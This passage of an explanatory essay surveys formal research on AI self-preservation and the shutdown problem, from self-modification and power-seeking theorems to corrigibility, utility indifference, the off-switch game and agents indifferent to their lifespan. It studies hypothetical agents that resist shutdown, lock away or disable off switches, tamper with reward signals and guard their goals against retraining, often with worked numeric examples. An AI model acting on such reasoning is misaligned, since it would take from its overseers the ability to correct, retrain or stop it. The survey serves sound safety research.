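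The reward-seeker accepts once it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. The threshold is again 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it would get by refusing, so an agent that earns half the maximum needs to be about 67 percent sure. For some goals, the goal-seeker accepts after ruling out the likelier ways of reaching them without changing itself. Even the knowledge-seeker accepts if the change is the only way left to produce observations it can learn from. Orseau and Ring aren't sure whether the prediction-seeker accepts. It may have little to gain, because it will learn to predict its world well after a limited number of mistakes even if it refuses.

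The survival agent never accepts an offer of maximum utility in exchange for its code. No such offer could be genuine, because the agent can reach maximum utility only by keeping that code. Orseau and Ring ask, "what would a survival agent fear from read-only environments?" Nothing else can alter its code in such an environment, so the agent only has to leave the code alone.

So the reward-seeker gives up its code in one paper and protects it no matter what in the other. The results are consistent because the agent follows the reward in both cases, and the simpleton receives full reward in the gambit but none in the later argument. Such an agent might cooperate with an operator who wanted to replace it if it believed fairly strongly that the rewards would continue afterwards, though an agent that already gets the maximum reward would gain nothing from being replaced.

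The gambit also exposed a flaw in the usual way of judging a learning agent, which is to compare its choices with those of a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton on its first step, the informed agent must do the same to share that history. Both then take the same action forever, so the learner makes no mistakes by this standard. Orseau and Ring looked for a better standard but found problems with every one they tried.

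### When is self-modification harmless?

Whether an agent rewrites itself depends on how it evaluates the result. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that changes its utility function so that everything scores 1. They compare three agents that would value this command differently:

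$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Bigr]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Bigr]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Each line is an expected sum of future utility, with γ making later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then (*u* with the subscript *k*+1), while the other two use their current one (*u* with the subscript *t*). The label "ig" means the agent ignores how the change will affect its later actions, and "re" means it takes this into account.

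Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent expects to earn 0.6 per step by playing chess, for a total of 60. If it types the command, it will stop caring about chess and earn only about 0.1 per step by its old utility function. The hedonistic agent values the command at 100, because its new utility function will score everything as 1, so it types it. The ignorant agent values both choices at 60, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it might type the command by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its chess will get worse, values the command at about 10, and leaves its utility function alone.

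Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. For the realistic agent, they prove that any version it might change itself into will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at its goal.

In the worst case, the hedonistic agent becomes something like the survival agent, caring only about staying in operation to enjoy its perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues point out that computer viruses are a very simple kind of survival agent and can already be hard to stop. But a utility function that gives every outcome a 1 also gives being switched off a 1, so the agent might not mind. Everitt and colleagues allow for both possibilities and leave open what would determine which one occurs.

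The realistic agent is safer from its own mistakes but harder for people to correct. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function and try to replace that function, the agent will judge the new one by the old one and resist, for the same reason it didn't type the command. Everitt and colleagues don't model the struggle that might follow, because in their formal setting only the agent can change its utility function.

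Their theorem doesn't cover the delusion box either. A realistic agent whose utility is its reward won't edit its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The theorem also assumes perfect reasoning. An agent that makes small errors could choose a slightly worse successor, which could then choose an even worse one.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another way self-modification can go wrong. An agent might change how it learns, or which changes it accepts, in a way that keeps its performance high for now but makes later corrections less effective. People could then lose the ability to correct the agent even if it had never seen them as a threat.

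### Putting the computer inside the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the 2012 paper by Orseau and Ring, does away with the indestructible computer in two stages.

The first stage puts the agent's memory in the environment along with its code, while the infinitely fast computer stays outside. If something rewrote the survival agent's memories but left its code alone, its utility function would still give it a 1 for survival, even though it was now acting on a false history. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. He also expected future AI systems to face a "gigantic number" of attempts to crack or modify them.

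In the second stage the environment runs the agent too. Orseau and Ring compare this to a computer with several memory tapes, one of which contains the agent. The environment uses that tape like any other. The value of the agent becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, and ρ is the probability that the world will produce that content, given what was there before. The formula no longer includes an action for the agent to choose. The designers make the only choice, a starting program of limited length, and the world determines what happens after that.

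The environment also now keeps changing while the agent thinks, so a slow plan may come too late. But the agent's actions can now affect the machine it runs on. It could improve the machine or protect its power supply, which would have been pointless when the computer was indestructible.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting program is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

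That program need not contain any representation of its utility function. It could dodge gliders by reflex, like an insect avoiding a hand, or it could predict where they come from and block them at the source. Only a program that makes such predictions has anything like a belief about threats. A designer who selects programs for survival could therefore get one that protects itself without such a belief, and might not be able to tell which kind it was from its behaviour alone.

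Orseau and Ring note that an agent whose code is in the world could predict that humans, who are part of its environment, will update it, such as by adding new sensors or making its code more efficient. A chess agent would welcome an update that helped it win more games, but the survival agent would treat the same update as its own destruction because the new code would not be the original.

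## Does knowing it can be stopped give an agent a reason to survive?

Nobody has much reason to build an AI whose goal is to survive. Companies want systems that write software or plan deliveries, and the worry is that these systems would still try to keep running because that would help them achieve their goals.

### From a goal to a reason

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His argument for a drive towards self-protection, which Bostrom later refined, goes roughly like this:

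1. The agent has a goal that the future can serve well or badly.
2. It expects its own later actions to serve that goal.
3. If it stops running, it won't take those actions.
4. Nobody else would serve the goal as well in its place.
5. The goal therefore goes better if the agent keeps running, so the agent has a reason to keep running.

Suppose a program is running a delivery round with 200 parcels left. If someone stops it at noon, the parcels stay in the depot, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. The same argument would apply to making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, so it seems to cover most goals. But if a human dispatcher would finish the round equally well, step 4 fails and the program no longer has that reason. People who give the argument often leave steps 2 and 4 unstated.

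An agent can also have a reason to do something and not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help most agents to the claim that most agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, similarly says that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

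Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power or survival so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. The five steps give good support to the claim that survival is useful, but much less to the claim that an agent will fight for it. They barely address how far it would go.

### Does a will to live need evolution?

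In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. When the surviving astronaut starts removing its memory modules, HAL says it is afraid. An essay from Human Progress argues that such stories project our own nature onto machines. Animals want to stay alive because natural selection favoured those that did. Human designers decide which AI systems to keep, much as breeders do with dogs, so the essay argues that there is no reason to expect AI to have a survival instinct.

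The essay quotes a similar objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who writes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as an example of highly intelligent beings without this defect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for the view that people may worry about power-seeking machines because they treat machines as if they were human.

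The usual reply is Stuart Russell's remark, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that wants to deliver coffee can work this out through means-and-ends reasoning without having evolved, which defeats the claim that only evolution could produce a wish to survive. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, applies the same reasoning to a superintelligent AI with no innate survival instinct. Pinker's example doesn't help the objection much either, because it concerns domination, and the essay acknowledges in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation.

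The essay's better argument is about the kind of goal that designers give a machine. A chess engine's goal is too narrow to make it resist being unplugged, like that of the robot with only one game to play tonight. The essay proposes that designers give every AI system goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to further instructions. A robot with such a goal hasn't failed if someone switches it off halfway to the coffee machine, so Russell's remark doesn't apply to it.

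The essay also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown, but this penalty seems too weak. Suppose the system expects 50 more points if it keeps running. It gets none of them if it accepts shutdown, but if it resists with a 90 percent chance of being caught, it can still expect 5. The penalty would have to leave the system worse off than shutdown does.

Neither side shows what sort of goals AI systems will have. The essay explains why designers should want limited goals, but not why training would reliably produce them. Russell's remark assumes that a robot told to stop would still care whether the coffee arrives. Even on the essay's account, a survival drive would emerge if AI systems competed and reproduced without human control, or if they escaped and copied themselves.

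### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner and colleagues tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically. They asked how many goals make it best for an agent to stay on, without assuming that the agent has any instincts. Their agents move between a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building, and collect a reward in each. Being off is also a state, but the agent can never leave it.

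Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of three rooms or switch itself off, and that the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers. Being off is worth 4 points in six of them, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would switch itself off in six cases and stay on in eighteen. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, it would switch itself off in one case in a thousand.

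Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Any reward function can be reshuffled by changing which states get which rewards. If the agent could settle in at least two states other than the off state, more reshufflings favour avoiding the off state than favour ending up in it. In their Pac-Man example, if the player turns left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on one final screen. If it turns right, it can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turning right is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's usual score.

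They also measure how much power each state gives an agent, meaning its ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

*V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, and γ sets how much later steps count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change it. It averages over possible reward functions *R*, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

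The theorem applies to death as it does to any other permanent condition. It also implies that most reward functions don't make a robot stand forever in the exact centre of a room. Fewer reward functions favour shutdown than favour avoiding it, because shutdown is one outcome among many and the agent can't reach any others afterwards.

The original results cover only agents that act perfectly in a world they can fully observe. Turner acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that neither condition will hold in the real world. He and Prasad Tadepalli therefore extended the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The extended argument depends on whether changing an agent's goal or settings can redirect its choice. One of their examples is a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It picks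 option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. If A were shutdown, the rule would avoid it at five of the six settings without doing any planning. A "stubborn" rule that picks A at every setting is an exception, because no setting can redirect it.

### What the count leaves out

The main difficulty is the step from a claim about most reward functions to a claim about most AI systems. Thorstad illustrates it with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to reassign the numbers so that he would prefer a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

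An AI system's goals likewise come from a training process, which doesn't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that some reshufflings may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals. It is less useful once we know something about the training, though that knowledge could also raise our estimate of the risk.

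Thorstad also imagines a place called Dreamland to show how much the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Dreamland replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, but then counting states was a poor guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

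Dreamland seems a strong objection to the counting argument but a weak one to Russell's. Counting sheep in Dreamland doesn't get coffee delivered, so a robot that wants coffee delivered has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being off. That reason comes from caring about something in the outside world and depends little on the number of available states.

The count also doesn't cover harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which value the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen. Thorstad notes that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it to save whales.

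### Agents with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what it wants. Sia's desires give every possible world a score. Each world has the same expected score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and learning one world's score doesn't help us predict another's. Gallow then proves that for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. So it is as likely to prefer a given plan in which it dies as a given plan in which it survives.

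A commenter on Gallow's draft explained why this need not contradict Turner and colleagues. Suppose Sia has four equally predictable plans, one of which ends in shutdown. The shutdown plan beats each of the others half the time, as Gallow proves, but it beats all three only a quarter of the time, so Sia will probably stay on. Gallow replied that plans that keep more choices open have the advantage of being more numerous, but may also be less predictable, which counts against them. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in the commenter's more realistic example.

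Sia is more likely to choose a plan whose outcome is predictable. A plan that could lead to many different worlds gets the average of their scores, which will usually be middling, while a plan that leads to one known world could score very high or very low, so it has a better chance of scoring highest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia has a 38 percent chance of choosing the most predictable of three options and a 29 percent chance of choosing the least predictable. It's unclear whether this makes Sia more or less likely to preserve itself. Gallow suggests that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, protecting its life may have less predictable results than ending it.

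He does find that Sia tends to favour actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose a different prize is offered on each of ten days, and Sia can take only one. One plan takes the first day's prize, and the other nine wait. If Sia's desires are random, it will wait nine times out of ten.

Keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive, though. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan involves taking the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

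Sia also tends to protect its current desires. Suppose it can choose either tea or coffee tomorrow, but changing its desires today would make it choose coffee. If it wants tea, it has a reason to keep its desires, and if it wants coffee, the change makes no difference unless it also cares about the change itself. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to keep its desires than change them, even if it may care about the change itself. He thinks such an agent may resist a shutdown intended to change what it wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third co-author, disputes the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

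Gallow concludes that these tendencies only weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also acknowledges that his assumption of random desires is odd for a system that people have trained.

### Survival as a wider choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a clearer account of why survival is useful. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes it might care about. Death ends an agent's influence over those outcomes. If it survives, it can often get the same result by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

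Suppose that without the agent, a good, a middling and a bad outcome are equally likely, and the agent values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Shutdown is then worth 0.5 to the agent. If staying on would let it move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, it would move them from the bad outcome to the good one, and survival would be worth 0.6. An agent that wanted the bad outcome would also gain, by moving probability from the good outcome to the bad one. Only an agent that valued all three outcomes equally would gain nothing.

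The agent would also accept a plan with up to about a 17 percent chance of guaranteeing the bad outcome if the plan otherwise kept it running. Tarsney proves more generally that when survival widens an agent's choices in every direction like this, almost any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer to survive and will accept at least a small risk to do so.

He calls it a modest idealisation to assume that doing nothing is equivalent to being dead. The assumption doesn't always hold. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an AI uses electricity even while doing nothing, so it could prefer to be off.

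A bigger limitation is that an AI system rarely faces a simple choice between surviving and being shut down. It might have to choose between accepting close supervision and attempting a risky escape, each of which would give it some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair of choices and also predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

His proof uses an example that, in simplified form, has four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the others should take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid the outcome it dreads, while the second option gives it only a 5/6 chance. If the agent wants only one outcome, it should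 take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option it would see as more power.

Tarsney makes an important exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. He thinks the theory would predict much less in a world of many competing powers.

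Tarsney also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. The example doesn't apply to people and an AI that want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney hasn't worked out formally when an agent in that position would try to disempower the others.

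### What does an agent lose by dying?

All these arguments depend on the value the agent assigns to being dead. Martin and colleagues interpret the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as its chance of dying, and prove that AIXI behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program this value, because missing probability adds nothing to the expected total reward.

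Suppose an agent has ten steps left. A safe job gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A risky job gives 0.7 per step but has a 20 percent chance of killing the agent before it receives any reward. The agent can also switch itself off immediately. The table shows the expected total reward for each option when the designers add the same amount to every reward.

| Change to every reward | Safe job | Risky job | Switching itself off | What the agent chooses |
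|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5.6 | 0 | Risky job |
| Add 1 | 15 | 13.6 | 0 | Safe job |
| Subtract 1 | −5 | −2.4 | 0 | Switching itself off |

Such a change normally wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour, because it would raise or lower every option equally. Here it doesn't apply to the steps after death, since a dead agent receives no rewards. If the designers included death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 from its reward too, the agent would go back to choosing the risky job.

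Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death when no reward is negative and at least one option has some value. It seeks death when all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

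An agent's attitude to survival can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, even when its preferences among jobs stay the same. This effect comes from AIXI's unusual mathematics, and Martin and colleagues caution against assuming that practical agents will behave the same way. But anyone who builds an agent has to settle somehow what stopping is worth compared with carrying on, and that choice can matter as much as the task.

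Martin and colleagues also find that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a safe world and one with a 10 percent chance of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it will put the chance that it is in the dangerous world at about 26 percent, and after fifty, at about half a percent. Its confidence grows even if it is in the dangerous world, because only its own death could prove that it is.

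This confidence covers only the risks that the agent has taken. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it has no new evidence about whether jumping would kill it. Similarly, an agent might conclude that its operators' threats were empty if it had defied them many times without consequences, but it would have no reason to think so if it had always obeyed. Survival could therefore weaken an agent's belief that people endanger it. An AI system that can read about other systems being shut down has further evidence that AIXI lacks in this example.

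### What can outweigh the reason

Even when survival would help an agent, something still has to lead it to choose a plan that protects its survival. Bensinger has argued that the danger comes from the task itself, because a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. Turner proved the power-seeking theorems but has since objected that picking a plan at random already assumes something about how the AI chooses.

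Suppose 100 plans would complete a research project, and 90 of them involve disabling the off switch. A system that picked a plan at random would disable the switch 90 percent of the time. One that rejected every such plan would choose from the other ten, perhaps accepting a 70 percent chance of success instead of 80. The world determines how much lower the odds are with the safer plans, but whether the system accepts those odds depends on its values and how it searches for plans. Turner accepts that if no safe plan exists, the danger does come from attempting the task. He also allows that training an AI very hard for success might produce one that tends to choose dangerous plans.

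We can put the main considerations into a simple inequality. An agent that maximises expected utility will resist shutdown when

$$q\,(V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}})>c$$

Here *V*ₒₙ and *V*ₒff are how well the agent's goals would be met if it stayed on and if it was switched off. Resisting would raise its chance of staying on by *q*, and *c* is the total downside of resisting, including punishment and harm to other things it values.

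An AI halfway through translating an archive might value the finished translation at 100 and an unfinished one at 0. Resisting shutdown would raise its chance of staying on by 50 percentage points, but would also lose it 10 points of value. If nobody else would finish the work, resisting gains it 50 points, more than the 10 it loses, so it resists. If a newer system would take over and produce a translation worth 95, resisting gains it only 2.5 points, so it accepts shutdown. If the newer system's translation would be better than its own, the AI has a reason to want to be replaced. LessWrong Wiki gives an extreme version of this, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over.

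The reason to survive is very common, but its strength varies widely. It is strongest for an agent with a long-term goal that nobody else will pursue, because such an agent loses almost everything it values when it stops. Only the drawbacks of resisting, or another value such as honesty or concern for people, would then hold it back. Another system could finish most of the jobs that people give to AI systems. That would satisfy an AI that wanted an archive translated, but not one that wanted to do the translating itself.

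## Could an agent know it can be shut down and not mind?

An AI that wants to do the translating itself needs some idea of what counts as itself. This is usually obvious for a person, who has one body. A language model can run on hundreds of machines, hold thousands of conversations at once, and then sit unused on a disk for years. Whether a shutdown threatens it depends on which of these it cares about.

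### What counts as survival for software?

A language model's parameters are also called its weights. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

| What the AI wants to preserve | Does switching off one machine end it? | What does a backup change? |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | Yes, if it runs only there | It can resume from a saved state, though an AI that wanted to run without a break would still object |
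| A conversation | No, if the text is stored elsewhere | Another copy of the model can continue from the saved text |
| A set of weights | No, unless that machine has the only copy | The AI has little to fear until someone plans to delete every copy |
| A line of successor models | No | Very little, because newer models continue the line |
| A goal that others carry on | No, if someone else takes over the work | It matters only if nobody else would do the work |

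Fisher writes in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that in an AI, the fear of dying might become a fear of having no proper backup and of never being turned on again. He considers backups a matter of good engineering and restarting a matter of trust.

An AI that cares about its task needs both a backup and a likely restart, because a backup that nobody runs won't finish the task. When nobody else would finish its work, the translating AI gained 50 points by resisting shutdown and lost 10. If its operators save its state and it is 90 percent sure that they will restart it, accepting shutdown is worth 90 of the 100 points it gives a finished archive. Resisting then gains only 5 points and still loses 10, so it accepts. It would resist if it were less than 80 percent sure of a restart.

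Backups also help less against retraining. If engineers change a model's goals and keep the old weights on a disk, the old goals no longer guide anything. An AI that wanted those goals pursued would have nearly as much reason to resist retraining as to resist deletion.

Fisher suggests building an AI as an individual with many replaceable parts, like a colony of ants or honeybees, so that losing one part wouldn't threaten it. This protects the AI well when machines break, but the company that owns it can still retire every copy at once. Spreading an AI over many machines could therefore leave people as the main danger to it.

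### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Several researchers have tried to design an agent that understands all this and still lets people stop it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Such an AI lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

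Soares and colleagues reject the idea of simply penalising an AI for blocking its off switch, because the AI would still have a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

"Corrigibility" studies a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function rewards ordinary work, and another rewards shutting down after a press. The difficulty is deciding how much shutdown should be worth. Suppose a robot expects 100 points from its work, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will press the button. The robot can lock the door to the button room, but loses 5 points by doing so. If shutdown earns it 40 points, leaving the door open is worth 82 points on average and locking it is worth 95,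 so it locks the door. If shutdown earns 150, the robot will press the button itself, or behave badly enough to make someone else press it. It leaves the button alone only if shutdown and work are worth about the same.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to keep the two equal even when nobody fully understands the AI's goals. He imagines a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. If the AI values the explosion exactly as much as its absence, it has no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues write a version of this for the shutdown button:

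$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if someone does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]$$

Here *U*ₙ rewards ordinary work, *U*ₛ rewards shutting down, and *a*₁ is the agent's first action. The correction *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. This agent provably shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any expected utility to make a press more or less likely.

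Unfortunately, the agent also has no reason to keep the button useful, because it plans as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it. *Human Control* (2023) also finds that such agents may build helpers that resist correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related flaw in a simpler version of the method. An agent built that way would have a reason to dismantle its button if it could put the parts to slightly better use.

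The correction can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown when it gets bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the score it would have expected from carrying on rises to 10. The correction gives the agent that score when it is shut down, so it gets 10 either way. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but they consider the problem with helpers harder.

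They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that has started work in the world. If it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane immediately could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference is meant to make an agent not care whether people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that has a reason to want people to be able to stop it. The agent is a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a particular person, but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan immediately, propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

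Suppose the plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining her 40 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 50, and she knows which it will do.

| The robot's choice | If the plan helps her (60%) | If the plan harms her (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 40 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait for her decision | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because she will stop the robot only if the plan would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its switch. If it is unsure whether the plan would help or harm her, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone. The robot knows that she can stop it, so it has a threat belief in the sense used here. But it has no reason to act on that belief, because it can learn about its own goal from her decision, which it could not do from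 a power cut caused by lightning.

This depends on the robot's doubt and on the person's judgement. If the robot is 60 percent confident that the plan helps her and she makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, waiting is still worth 19.6 points, so the robot waits. But if it has learned enough to be 95 percent sure, acting immediately is worth 35.5 and waiting about 34, so it bypasses the switch. The robot would wait with an error rate of up to about 45 percent at 60 percent confidence, but only up to about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence. A robot that was certain the plan was good wouldn't wait if she made any errors. That can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

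*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it has some doubt about what the person wants. Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much doubt makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also warn that if the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

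Doubt won't make an AI accept being shut down if it has the wrong idea of what would settle that doubt. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy, but the AI would resist being turned off because that would stop it from drugging people.

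In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more hopeful about what a request can do. His dog would like to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an AI that cared about people's wishes would have a reason to comply. The argument fails for an AI with almost no such concern. Thorstad replies that assuming so little concern goes much further than assuming imperfect obedience, since his dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me". But for thousands of years people have bred dogs to live with them, whereas an AI has to get its concern for people from training.

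### Agents that don't prefer a longer life

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that when it has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either one will make it prefer that one. For example, if the agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, it will prefer the long one once that life is made slightly better.

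People's preferences aren't always like this. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so when chocolate chips make the mint better. Thornley proposes training AI agents to choose at random in the same way between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. The agents can still have strong preferences between lives of the same length. "POST" stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent.

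With some further conditions, Thornley derives that such an agent will never give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. For example, in a test question from *Towards shutdownable agents*, an AI is summarising a legal case. There is a 65 percent chance that it will shut down early and produce a summary scoring 3, and a 35 percent chance that it will shut down late and produce one scoring 9. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7.

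An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script, because that raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. The script would lower its score from 3 to 1 if it stopped early, and from 9 to 7 if it stopped late, so the agent doesn't write it. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants only paperclips, because resisting shutdown almost always uses resources that could have gone into paperclips. Designers could therefore get the agent's goal wrong and still be able to switch it off.

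The agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user \$1 now or \$3 at the next step, and may shut down in between. The first option earns \$1 whether or not the agent shuts down early, so its total across the two possible lengths is 2. The second earns nothing if the agent shuts down early and \$3 if it doesn't, so its total is 3, and the agent chooses it. But the rule ignores how likely each length is, so the agent would make the same choice even if early shutdown were 99 percent likely, when taking the \$1 would be more sensible.

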